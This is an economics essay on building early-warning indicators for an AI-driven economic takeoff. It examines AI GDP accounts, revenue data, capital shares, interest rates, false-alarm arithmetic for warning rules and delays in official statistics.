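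A shift toward machinery, metals and energy would therefore be a warning in itself, and it would begin before the fastest growth. There is little sign of it so far. The Kansas City Fed finds that almost all the growth in US manufacturing capacity has been in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, while capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level.

### AI as an island

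Korinek and McKelvey separate AI from the rest of the economy differently when they calculate AI GDP. They imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories sit on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity, labor and chips, exports AI services, and invests in new models by training them. AI GDP is the value of the island's services and training minus the inputs it imports.

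| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2025 | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research | 18.5 | 109.6 | Half of all spending on AI computing |
| AI services | 27.7 | 164.4 | The other half, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Data-center labor | −0.1 | −0.4 | A constant number of staff for a given amount of rack space |
| Electricity | −2.3 | −11.9 | Power use multiplied by industrial prices |
| Labor for AI services | −1.9 | −11.0 | 10 percent of spending on inference |
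| AI GDP | 41.9 | 250.7 | |

In 2025 the island produced about $274 billion of training and services with $23 billion of imported inputs. Chips and buildings don't affect the total, because the island imports them.

The account combines activity that official statistics divide among many industries. It also shows that the island's terms of trade, the prices of its exports relative to those of its imports, are worsening as AI services become cheaper.

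AI GDP adds little as a warning signal for anyone who already tracks spending on computing, because nearly every entry is a fixed multiple of estimated spending on computing. In 2025, AI GDP grew 144.6 percent and spending on computing grew 142.3 percent. The multiples are also uncertain. If AI companies charged twice the cost of computing instead of 1.5 times, AI GDP would have been about $306 billion. If inference took three quarters of the computing instead of half, it would have been about $273 billion.

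The labor figures matter most for detecting a takeoff, and they are also the weakest. If the loop is closing, the island should need less human labor for each dollar it produces. But labor for AI services is assumed to be a fixed 10 percent of inference spending, so that figure could not show the change. The account also omits the pay of AI researchers, whose replacement would be the first sign of automated research.

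The account also doesn't measure trade between AI companies, because sales within the island cancel out, as they do in ordinary GDP. It leaves out the AI tools that laboratories use in their own research too, since these never leave the island. The island still depends on the human economy for every chip, so the network-adjusted share for electronics is a useful complement that shows whether people are still needed to make the island's equipment.

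### What companies earn from AI

Company revenue is the most timely evidence of sales by AI firms. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue converted to an annual rate. This rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye note that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that each further year of such growth would be important evidence.

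Most of the recent increase probably came from businesses, since consumers were spending little on these tools in 2025. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration in 2026 began when coding agents became good enough for wide use. The acceleration could fade once most software firms have adopted them.

Official data have begun to show the change. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI model makers now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. This share indicates how large the model makers are, but not who their customers are.

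Data on purchases are less consistent. More than half of businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026) reports adoption by about 20 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey and 58 to 78 percent in other studies. These surveys also count a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that runs thousands of agents.

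AI sales can grow without adding to total sales. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI providers took 8 percent of the spending tracked by Zip, a maker of procurement software, and calls this evidence that companies are moving money from traditional software to AI. If a company cancels a $100 software license and spends the $100 on AI, gross output doesn't change.

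Adding up the revenue of different AI companies can overstate the size of the market. Suppose a coding-tool company charges a customer $100 and pays a laboratory $60 for the model behind the tool, and the laboratory pays a cloud company $40 for computing. The three companies report $200 of AI revenue, but the customer paid only $100. Estimates of the market vary widely, partly because they include different things. You and Bye cite a figure of nearly $200 billion a year for generative AI. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that firms will need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their investments. They put this at five to six times what firms earn now on the broadest definition, which implies current revenue of roughly $500 billion.

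### Broad categories and old tables

An input-output table can reveal a loop only if it separates the industries in the loop from the rest. If statisticians combined the two industries in the earlier example, they would see only the average capital share, 41 percent before automation and 53 percent after. The US tables have this problem with AI, because no product category covers AI alone. Trade data don't solve it. Highfill and colleagues find that even detailed semiconductor categories mix AI chips with others, and they suggest that BEA might have to rely on financial reports from companies such as Nvidia or buy data from private firms.

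The detailed tables are also old, because BEA compiles them only about every five years and publishes them years later. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow, starts from the US tables for 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. Newer tables group products into much broader industries. An analyst can update wages and profits while keeping the old pattern of purchases, but would then miss a machine maker that replaced its human suppliers with AI services, which is the change that could close the loop.

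### Mergers and transfers abroad

Gross output falls when firms merge, or when one starts to make what it used to buy, even if the work stays the same. Carollo and colleagues name five organizations that dominate American AI development: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. Gross output includes the sale when Anthropic rents computing from a cloud company, but there is generally no sale to record when Google DeepMind uses Google's data centers.

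The network-adjusted capital share is a better indicator than the growth of gross output because a merger doesn't change how much of a customer's dollar ends up with workers and how much with owners, provided that the tables still separate the product from others. But neither measure would show the effect of automated researchers that work only for their own laboratory until that laboratory sold something new or reported lower pay.

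Multinational companies can also move sales from one country to another on paper. Suppose an American laboratory spends $1 billion training a model and transfers the rights to its own foreign subsidiary, which sells the service worldwide. The company sets the price of the transfer, often with taxes in mind, so recorded American exports might be $500 million or $5 billion. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets there, though Irish factories and offices had not become that much more productive. That rise exceeds the 19 percent annual growth in Christiano's slow takeoff.

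Korinek and McKelvey's method avoids this error because it counts computing where data centers draw power rather than where a company books its sales. Physical trade is harder to follow. About half of US data-center spending goes to imports, according to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve study. Much of the trade between chip makers and cloud companies therefore crosses the border, and the US tables contain only one side of it.

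### Circular deals

Chip makers and cloud companies sometimes finance their own customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of an AI lab's shares. The lab pays that money to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips from the same chip maker. The chip maker now has its money back and owns part of the lab. Together, the cloud company and the chip maker report $20 billion of new sales, although no outside customer has paid anything.

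GDP does not fully remove these sales. It excludes the share purchase, which is not production, but counts the chips as investment. If the chips are made in the United States, GDP rises by $10 billion. It rises by $20 billion if the laboratory uses the computing for research, because BEA counts research as investment too.

The chips and computing in this example are real, so the statistics correctly count them as production. But the sales are little evidence of whether anyone outside the circle values the result. They also depend on investors continuing to supply money. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centers could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with more of it coming from forms of debt that hide the risk.

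A warning system could mistake circular deals for a takeoff because in both cases AI companies trade more with one another while sales to households lag behind. One way to tell them apart is to compare a laboratory's revenue from outside customers with its spending on computing. If that revenue covers a growing share of the spending, the expansion can pay for itself. If it doesn't, the laboratory might be part of a bubble, or it might be spending investors' money on automated research that has not yet produced anything to sell.

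## Combining the indicators into a warning rule

A speculative boom could raise AI investment, chip makers' profits and trade among AI companies at the same time, so counting how many indicators have moved is not enough. A warning system needs a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies which indicators must move, how far, and compared with what baseline.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), Nordhaus proposed six tests for an acceleration driven by information technology. He defined a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year, close to the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling.

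His theory depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labor. His simulation sets this elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1.25 and assumes that information capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years, and it passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
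|---|---|---|
| Is σ above 1? | Ambiguous | Estimates are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Positive | It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Positive | It was, though the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen |
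| Are the statistics missing a surge in productivity? | Negative | Productivity had not accelerated broadly in the industries that use information technology |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was not near. If they continued, capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock.

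A straight-line projection is a poor way to detect an acceleration. In Nordhaus's own model, capital's share rises faster as growth speeds up, so the projected date would be too late if a takeoff had already begun. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that the tests use little data, cover a short period and rely on strong assumptions about technology. The commenter still saw slow growth as evidence against an early singularity, because periods of acceleration or stagnation tend to persist.

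### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its Transformation Tracker on Nordhaus's list. It kept the tests for productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and dropped the other three. Two of those, σ and unmeasured productivity, lack regular, reliable estimates.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. Some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. But once growth depends on machines alone, output equals the stock of machines multiplied by their productivity, so the ratio falls as productivity rises.

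The lab then added more indicators, bringing the total to 12. The table groups them by what they measure and gives their July 1, 2026 ratings.

| Group | Indicator | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output growth | Neutral |
| | Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| | Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Interest rates | Real yield on 10-year US government bonds | Mild |
| Income | Capital share, whole economy | Strong |
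| | Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| | Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral |
| Information capital | Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| | Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral |
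| | Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

(Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain.)

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It allows departures from the trend to persist, because one year of unusually fast growth often follows another. In the simplest version of this model,

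xₜ = a + bt + uₜ

uₜ = φuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where xₜ is the indicator in year t, a + bt is the trend, uₜ is the departure from it, φ is the part of last year's departure that carries over, and eₜ is a new random shock.

The lab simulates many alternative histories from the fitted model. To allow for error in the original estimate, it refits the model to each history before simulating the years after 2019. It then compares a one-year average of the actual data with the simulated values. An average at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

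Suppose output growth averages 2.5 percent, φ is 0.6 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Departures from the average then have a standard deviation of 1.2 / √(1 − 0.6²), or 1.5 points. If they follow a normal distribution, growth of 3.8 percent counts as mild evidence and growth of 5.0 percent as strong. Ignoring persistence would lower the cut-off for strong evidence to 4.5 percent, and ordinary booms would cross it more often.

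The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker had two strong, four mild and six neutral ratings, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. An earlier version had two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings, because it rated real interest rates as neutral rather than mild. Both versions described rates in the same words, as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. So a small movement near a cut-off can change a rating without changing the lab's view of the evidence.

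### How often the rule would give a false alarm

An indicator that behaves as it did before 2020 still has a 5 percent chance of a strong reading. With 12 independent indicators, the chance of at least one strong reading by luck is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent.

False alarms this frequent would make the warning nearly useless, because takeoffs are rare. Suppose a takeoff has a 5 percent chance of beginning in a given year, and any strong reading triggers the alarm. About nine out of ten alarms would be false, even if the alarm never missed a real takeoff.

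However, the indicators are not independent. Faster output growth raises labor productivity growth unless people also work more hours, and power stations burn much of the fuel counted in primary energy. If the indicators within each of the table's five groups always moved together, and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one strong reading would be 23 percent. But several strong readings in the same group would then provide little more evidence than one.

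A better rule might require strong readings in two different groups. With five independent groups, this would happen by luck in about 2 percent of years. If the rule caught four out of five takeoffs, nearly two thirds of its alarms would be real. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would still be about 20 percent, and probably higher in practice, because an investment boom could raise information capital, interest rates and electricity use together.

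Another option is to raise the cut-off. Setting it at the 99.6th percentile for each of 12 independent indicators would reduce the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent. In the output example, growth would then have to reach 6.4 percent instead of 5.0 to trigger the alarm. The higher cut-off would not delay the alarm in the model where AI output triples every year, because growth is 7 percent in the first abnormal year. But if bottlenecks made growth rise slowly, the delay could be years.

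### Trends that began before AI

The two strong readings of July 2026 come from different groups, so they would trigger the two-group rule. But in its notes on both indicators, the lab describes only the continuation of a long upward trend.

They count as strong evidence because the lab centers each indicator's simulated range on the trend's 2010 value instead of extending the trend to the present. An indicator that keeps rising at its old pace therefore moves further and further above the range.

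Suppose a share rose by 0.4 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2019, and its departures from that trend had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The cut-off for strong evidence is then about 2.5 points above the 2010 level. The trend alone would cross it by 2017, before ChatGPT appeared, and would be 6.4 points above the 2010 level by 2026. If the lab had extended the trend, that 2026 reading would be neutral.

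The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is reasonable if the question is whether the economy is coming to run on machines and software. The baseline also avoids the errors that can come from extrapolating a trend. If an interest rate stood at 2 percent in 2010 and had been falling by 0.2 points a year, its trend would reach −1.2 percent in 2026. An ordinary rate of 2 percent would then look like a dramatic rise.

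A warning system has to detect a change, so it could require a reading to be unusually high compared with both its 2010 level and its extended trend. A steadily rising capital share would not trigger an alarm because it would not be unusually high compared with its trend, and the ordinary interest rate would not trigger one because it would not be unusually high compared with its 2010 level.

### Real interest rates

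Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, reflect what investors expect, so they could move years before output does. They are also available every trading day and are not revised.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or doubt they will be alive, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

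To see the size of the effect, suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and ignore people's general impatience to spend. The price of a bond that pays $1 in ten years is then today's consumption divided by consumption in ten years, averaged over all the futures investors consider possible. The bond is worth nothing in futures where humanity dies out.

| What investors expect over ten years | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
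|---|---|
| Growth of 2 percent a year | 2.0% |
| A 20 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth, otherwise 2 percent | 4.3% |
| A 20 percent chance of extinction, otherwise 2 percent annual growth | 4.3% |

The yield roughly doubles in both uncertain cases, so such a rise would be a sign that investors expected something extreme, but not of whether they were hopeful or afraid. Share prices are harder to interpret. Fear of extinction should lower them, but faster growth could lower them too, if higher interest rates reduced the present value of future profits by more than growth increased it.

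Chow and colleagues find that higher real yields on inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so these 10- to 20-year periods overlap and provide few independent observations. Chow and colleagues get similar results when they use inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds. The relationship holds only over long periods, because high rates slow the economy in the short run.

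In the original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In the second case, interest rates would give no warning.

By August 2026, real yields across major economies had risen to their highest in more than a decade, according to Robertson (2026) in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. He links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Such borrowing can push up yields whether or not the AI investment pays off, so the rise doesn't show that investors expect a takeoff.

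How bond yields react to AI news is a more direct test. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around major model releases on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If the releases made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen according to Chow and colleagues' argument.

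Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also discuss why yields might fall even if investors expect faster growth. For example, AI's gains might go mainly to wealthy households that save a lot. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that growth would help the government service its debt, making its bonds safer and reducing the yield investors demand.

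Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, asked whether AI could explain the rise in the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates put this rate about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. But over the three-day periods around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and most of the rest remains unexplained. The tracker's mild rating for interest rates is therefore weak evidence that markets expect a takeoff.

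There are two further objections to the theory. First, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI brought new products, such as life-extending treatments, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. Second, rates could rise for reasons other than growth. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a future in which households that are wealthier when AI labor is invented control more of it. He finds that competition for wealth could raise interest rates substantially beforehand.

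AI could move rates in either direction, so a warning rule should give their level little weight. A rise that occurred mainly around news of AI progress would deserve more weight.

### Productivity, adoption and jobs

US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far, because most of the increase came too early for AI to have caused it and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

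Surveys show that AI adoption is uneven. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

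Wide but light use of AI has little effect on productivity. If the firms that use AI produce 30 percent of output, and AI makes a tenth of their work 20 percent more productive, total productivity rises by 0.6 percent, or only 0.2 percentage points a year over three years.

Comparing industries is a more sensitive test, because the first gains should appear where firms use AI most. Highfill and Samuels found that after 2021, productivity grew much faster in industries with high AI use than in the rest. But their data end in 2023, when only 4.4 percent of companies reported using AI, so AI could hardly have caused most of the difference. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, but this pattern had been fairly consistent over time.

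Productivity in the information sector may be starting to diverge from the rest of the economy. It has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than productivity in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector includes AI model makers, which are counted as software publishers and produce a lot of revenue per worker, so some of the increase may come from their growth rather than from other firms' use of AI. Faster growth in finance and professional services as well would be better evidence that AI was raising productivity more widely.

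Employment data are also inconclusive. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but the overall effects look small and mixed. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers instead of laying people off. But in Highfill and Samuels' main model, AI is associated with a shift toward younger workers. Until researchers agree on the direction of the effect, youth employment cannot trigger a warning by itself.

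Soto and colleagues suggest which employment series to watch. They compare unemployment and participation among people aged 20 to 24 with the figures for those aged 25 to 54, and track job openings and layoffs in the information sector. Slower hiring would appear in openings before it appeared in layoffs. But many programmers work in professional and technical services, so following the information sector alone would miss them.

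### Using the order of events

Soto and colleagues combine indicators by stage instead of counting them. The stages run from better and cheaper AI, through investment and adoption, to productivity and employment. In July 2026, they judged that the economy was still in a buildout phase. A move to the last stage might show up as a lasting change in employment among workers exposed to AI, productivity gains linked to investment, or a widening productivity gap between exposed industries and the rest.

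The order helps distinguish a real transformation from a bubble, in which investment would surge but productivity never follow. It also gives a reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity has yet to respond. According to Highfill and Samuels, about 13 years passed between economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were missing from the productivity statistics and a consensus that computers had contributed significantly to growth.

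However, waiting for the last stage would use up most of the warning time. The sequence could also fail altogether in a software takeoff, because a laboratory could improve its models very quickly on existing chips before other firms adopted those models.

### A decision table

The table below shows the most likely pattern in each of four situations. A real episode could combine several of these patterns.

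| Evidence | Bubble | Ordinary diffusion | Industrial takeoff | Software takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute investment | Surges, then collapses | Grows, then levels off | Surges, along with orders for machinery and power equipment | May not change at first |
| Rents for AI chips | Fall sharply as customers run short of money | Fall gradually as supply catches up | Stay high while chips are scarce | May rise as laboratories compete for chips |
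| Electricity use | Rises less than capacity | Rises steadily | Accelerates across the economy | Changes little at first |
| Productivity | No lasting gain | Gains spread between industries over years | Accelerates sharply, led by manufacturing | Normal outside the laboratories |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Rises with chip makers' profits, then falls back | Changes little | Approaches 100 percent | Changes little at first |
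| AI capability | Keeps its earlier pace or slows | Improves steadily | Extends to most physical work | Accelerates faster than computing power grows |

The evidence from 2026 fits either ordinary diffusion or the early part of a bubble. Investment has surged and information-sector productivity has accelerated, but the economy as a whole has not. Normal energy growth and a flat network-adjusted capital share for electronics count strongly against an industrial takeoff. These official figures provide little evidence about a software takeoff.

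A warning rule for an industrial takeoff can reasonably require two groups of indicators to move, because factories, power plants and machines would affect several series at once. A software takeoff might not move a second official series in time, so a rule for detecting one can't require two groups and would have to rely mainly on the last row of the table.

Soto and colleagues include one measure that could help. The research organization METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. If the doubling time for this length fell from six months to three, the annual increase would rise from fourfold to sixteenfold. That change would justify an immediate check on whether laboratories had automated more of their research or had only bought more computing power. The measure covers only certain kinds of task,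 and it can miss models that a laboratory uses internally and has not submitted for testing.

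## How long detection and response take

Even a well-designed warning rule can't trigger until agencies have published the figures it uses. If growth speeds up on July 1, statisticians have to wait for the quarter to end, gather data, publish an estimate and revise it. Analysts then need enough quarters of data to tell a new trend from a temporary rise. Governments must decide on a response, and it must take effect, in the lead time that remains.

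### The release calendar

The first delay comes from averaging. BEA compares a quarter's average output with the previous quarter's, so if growth speeds up on the first day of a quarter, that quarter's growth rate shows only about half the increase. If annual growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent on July 1, BEA would report about 6 percent for the third quarter and 10 percent for the fourth.

BEA publishes its advance estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends and updates it at 60 and 90 days (BEA 2026). For the third quarter of 2026, BEA's *Release Schedule* set the advance estimate for October 29, nearly four months after the quarter began. GDI usually comes out a month later than GDP because it relies on wage records (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, 2024). The wait for other figures ranges from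 weeks to years.

| Figure | Period covered | First published after the period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI (Census Bureau survey) | Two weeks | A few weeks |
| Trade in goods and services | Month | About five weeks |
| Electricity sales | Month | About two months |
| GDP | Quarter | About 30 days |
| Output per hour | Quarter | Usually five to six weeks |
| GDI | Quarter | About 60 days, or 90 for the fourth quarter |
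| GDP by industry and by state | Quarter | About 90 days |
| Annual industry accounts | Year | About nine months |
| Capital used by each industry, in the joint growth account | Year | About 16 months |
| Detailed input-output tables | One year in five | Several years |

The figures that could best show machines replacing people along a supply chain are the slowest to appear. New categories are also slow to appear. BEA (2025) introduced data on business investment in data centers only in September 2025, well into the third year of the AI boom.

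Forecasting models can shorten the wait for GDP. GDPNow estimates growth from monthly data that agencies have already released. On August 26, 2026, two months before BEA's first figure, it put third-quarter growth at 4.6 percent (Atlanta Fed, *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent*, 2026). But such a model only predicts what BEA will publish, so it misses whatever GDP misses. It also can't show whether fast growth will last. On the day BEA raised its third-quarter estimate to 4.3 percent, GDPNow already pointed to a slowdown to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, 2026).

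### How much the first estimates change

The November revision of third-quarter 2026 growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, was larger than usual. Fixler and colleagues found that the average change from the first to the second estimate of real growth between 1999 and 2022 was 0.45 percentage points, up or down, and that nine in ten changes should fall between −0.87 and +1.07 points. Revisions over the first three months averaged 0.52 points between 2000 and 2024, and BEA reports that they have more than halved since 2010–2014.

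The larger revisions come later, when BEA receives tax records and fuller surveys or changes its methods. Fixler and colleagues compared early estimates with the latest available figures and found an average difference of 1.21 percentage points for the first estimate and 1.19 for the third. Waiting two months for the third estimate therefore brings analysts almost no closer to the eventual figure. If the 4.3 percent estimate changes as much as past second estimates have, the eventual figure has a 90 percent chance of falling between about 1.8 and 6.7 percent, a range that includes both an ordinary quarter and one of the fastest in decades.

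Estimates of GDP growth can keep changing for months after the first release. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA first estimated growth of 1.4 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* halved that to 0.7 percent, and BEA cut it to 0.5 percent in April 2026. By November, the figure in Brown's chart was 0.2 percent.

GDI is only a weak check on GDP. BEA estimated that GDI grew 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which seemed to confirm the GDP figure. But Fixler and colleagues found that the third estimate of GDI growth differed from the latest one by an average of 1.91 percentage points, compared with 1.26 for GDP, with neither adjusted for inflation.

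Estimates of investment change more than those of GDP. For equipment and intellectual property, the category that includes servers and software, the average difference between the first and latest estimates of real growth was 4.72 percentage points. But revisions matter less for an investment signal, because the signal is so much larger. Information processing equipment was first reported to have grown 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and if that figure were cut by several times the average revision, it would still show an obvious boom.

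### What the 2025 shutdown left out

This calendar holds only when the statistical agencies are open. From October 1 to November 12, 2025, a lapse in funding closed much of the US government. BEA canceled its advance estimate for the third quarter and published its first estimate for the quarter on December 23 (BEA, 2025). That was 12 weeks after the quarter ended, almost three times the usual wait.

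Agencies could publish some figures late, but they could not interview people about a month that had passed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never conducted its October household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. Axios' *The shutdown-imposed data gap could be permanent* (2025) explains that payroll figures were easier to recover because they come from businesses, whose answers often arrive late anyway. The household survey also provides the unemployment rate for young workers, one of the series that might show AI's effect on hiring.

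The price data had a similar gap. BLS canceled its October report on consumer prices, as Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported. It carried September's figures forward for the October prices it had not collected, so the change measured in November included two months of price movements. BEA had to fill in the missing prices when it calculated real GDP for the fourth quarter. According to BLS, collection of the household spending data used to weight products in the consumer price index did not resume until December 5.

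A missing month of data does little harm to a warning system that tracks slow trends, but it could do much more harm in a takeoff that develops within a few quarters, because each figure would be a larger share of the evidence.

### The arithmetic of detection

Analysts also have to decide how many quarters of fast growth amount to a new trend. The answer depends on the size of the acceleration (δ) compared with the noise in quarterly growth (σ), which is the standard deviation of growth around its trend. An average over n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, the same standard as the Stanford tracker's cut-off for strong evidence, the average must exceed the old trend by 1.645 standard errors. For the test to catch a real acceleration four times out of five, the true rise must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting δ equal to the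 sum and solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.84)σ/δ)²

With σ at 2 percentage points, a 2-point acceleration takes (2.485 × 2/2)², or about 6 quarters, to confirm.

| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed if σ = 2 | Quarters needed if σ = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25 | 167 |
| 2 points | 6 | 42 |
| 4 points | 2 | 10 |
| 8 points | 1 | 3 |
| 17 points (from 2 to 19 percent) | 1 | 1 |

A σ of 2 is reasonable for ordinary years. The higher value is the standard deviation that Fixler and colleagues report for 1999 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic's enormous swings. Because δ is squared, an acceleration half as large takes four times as long to confirm. A jump to Christiano's 19 percent can therefore show up in GDP almost at once, even in turbulent times, but confirming the first extra percentage point of growth could take more than six years.

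Most of the test's assumptions make detection look easier than it is. The test assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, knows when the acceleration began, and runs the test only once. It also assumes that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. If three tenths of one quarter's departure from trend carried over into the next, confirming a 1-point rise would take about 46 quarters instead of 25. Errors in the estimates add more noise. If those errors were independent of actual growth, an analyst who used only BEA's first estimates would need about 10 quarters to confirm a 2-point rise.

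The formula also treats the acceleration as a single step. If growth instead rose by 0.25 percentage points every quarter, the test would take 11 quarters. By then, growth would be almost 3 points above its old rate and still rising.

For a test on a single quarter, with a trend of 2 percent and a σ of 2, the alarm threshold is 5.3 percent. The third quarter of 2026, at 4.3 percent, is below that threshold. An analyst who repeated the test every quarter would still get a false alarm about once every five years.

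### How long economists took in the past

The record of earlier changes is mostly about productivity. US output per hour grew by an average of about 1.5 percent a year from 1973, then by nearly 3 percent. Economists now date the change to between 1995 and 1997. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that experts published each winter, without the benefit of hindsight.

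| Estimated long-run growth, percent a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The estimates barely moved until 1999 and jumped in 2000, three to five years after the surge began. The Council of Economic Advisers was no faster to recognize the slowdown in the 1970s, lowering its estimate from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979.

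Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduces how forecasters learned:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest annual growth − old estimate)

Under this rule, forecasters need almost six years to recognize half of a permanent rise. A takeoff would get their attention sooner because the surprise would be large. If growth went from 2 to 19 percent, they would raise their estimate by about 2 points in the first year, more than any of the three estimates rose between 1995 and 2001.

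Slow learning also limits what bond markets can reveal. In Edge and colleagues' model, long-term interest rates rise immediately if investors recognize faster growth at once. If investors learn gradually from productivity data, rates rise gradually too, as they did in the late 1990s. In that case, bond yields could give an earlier warning than the official data only if investors had better evidence from another source, such as AI laboratories.

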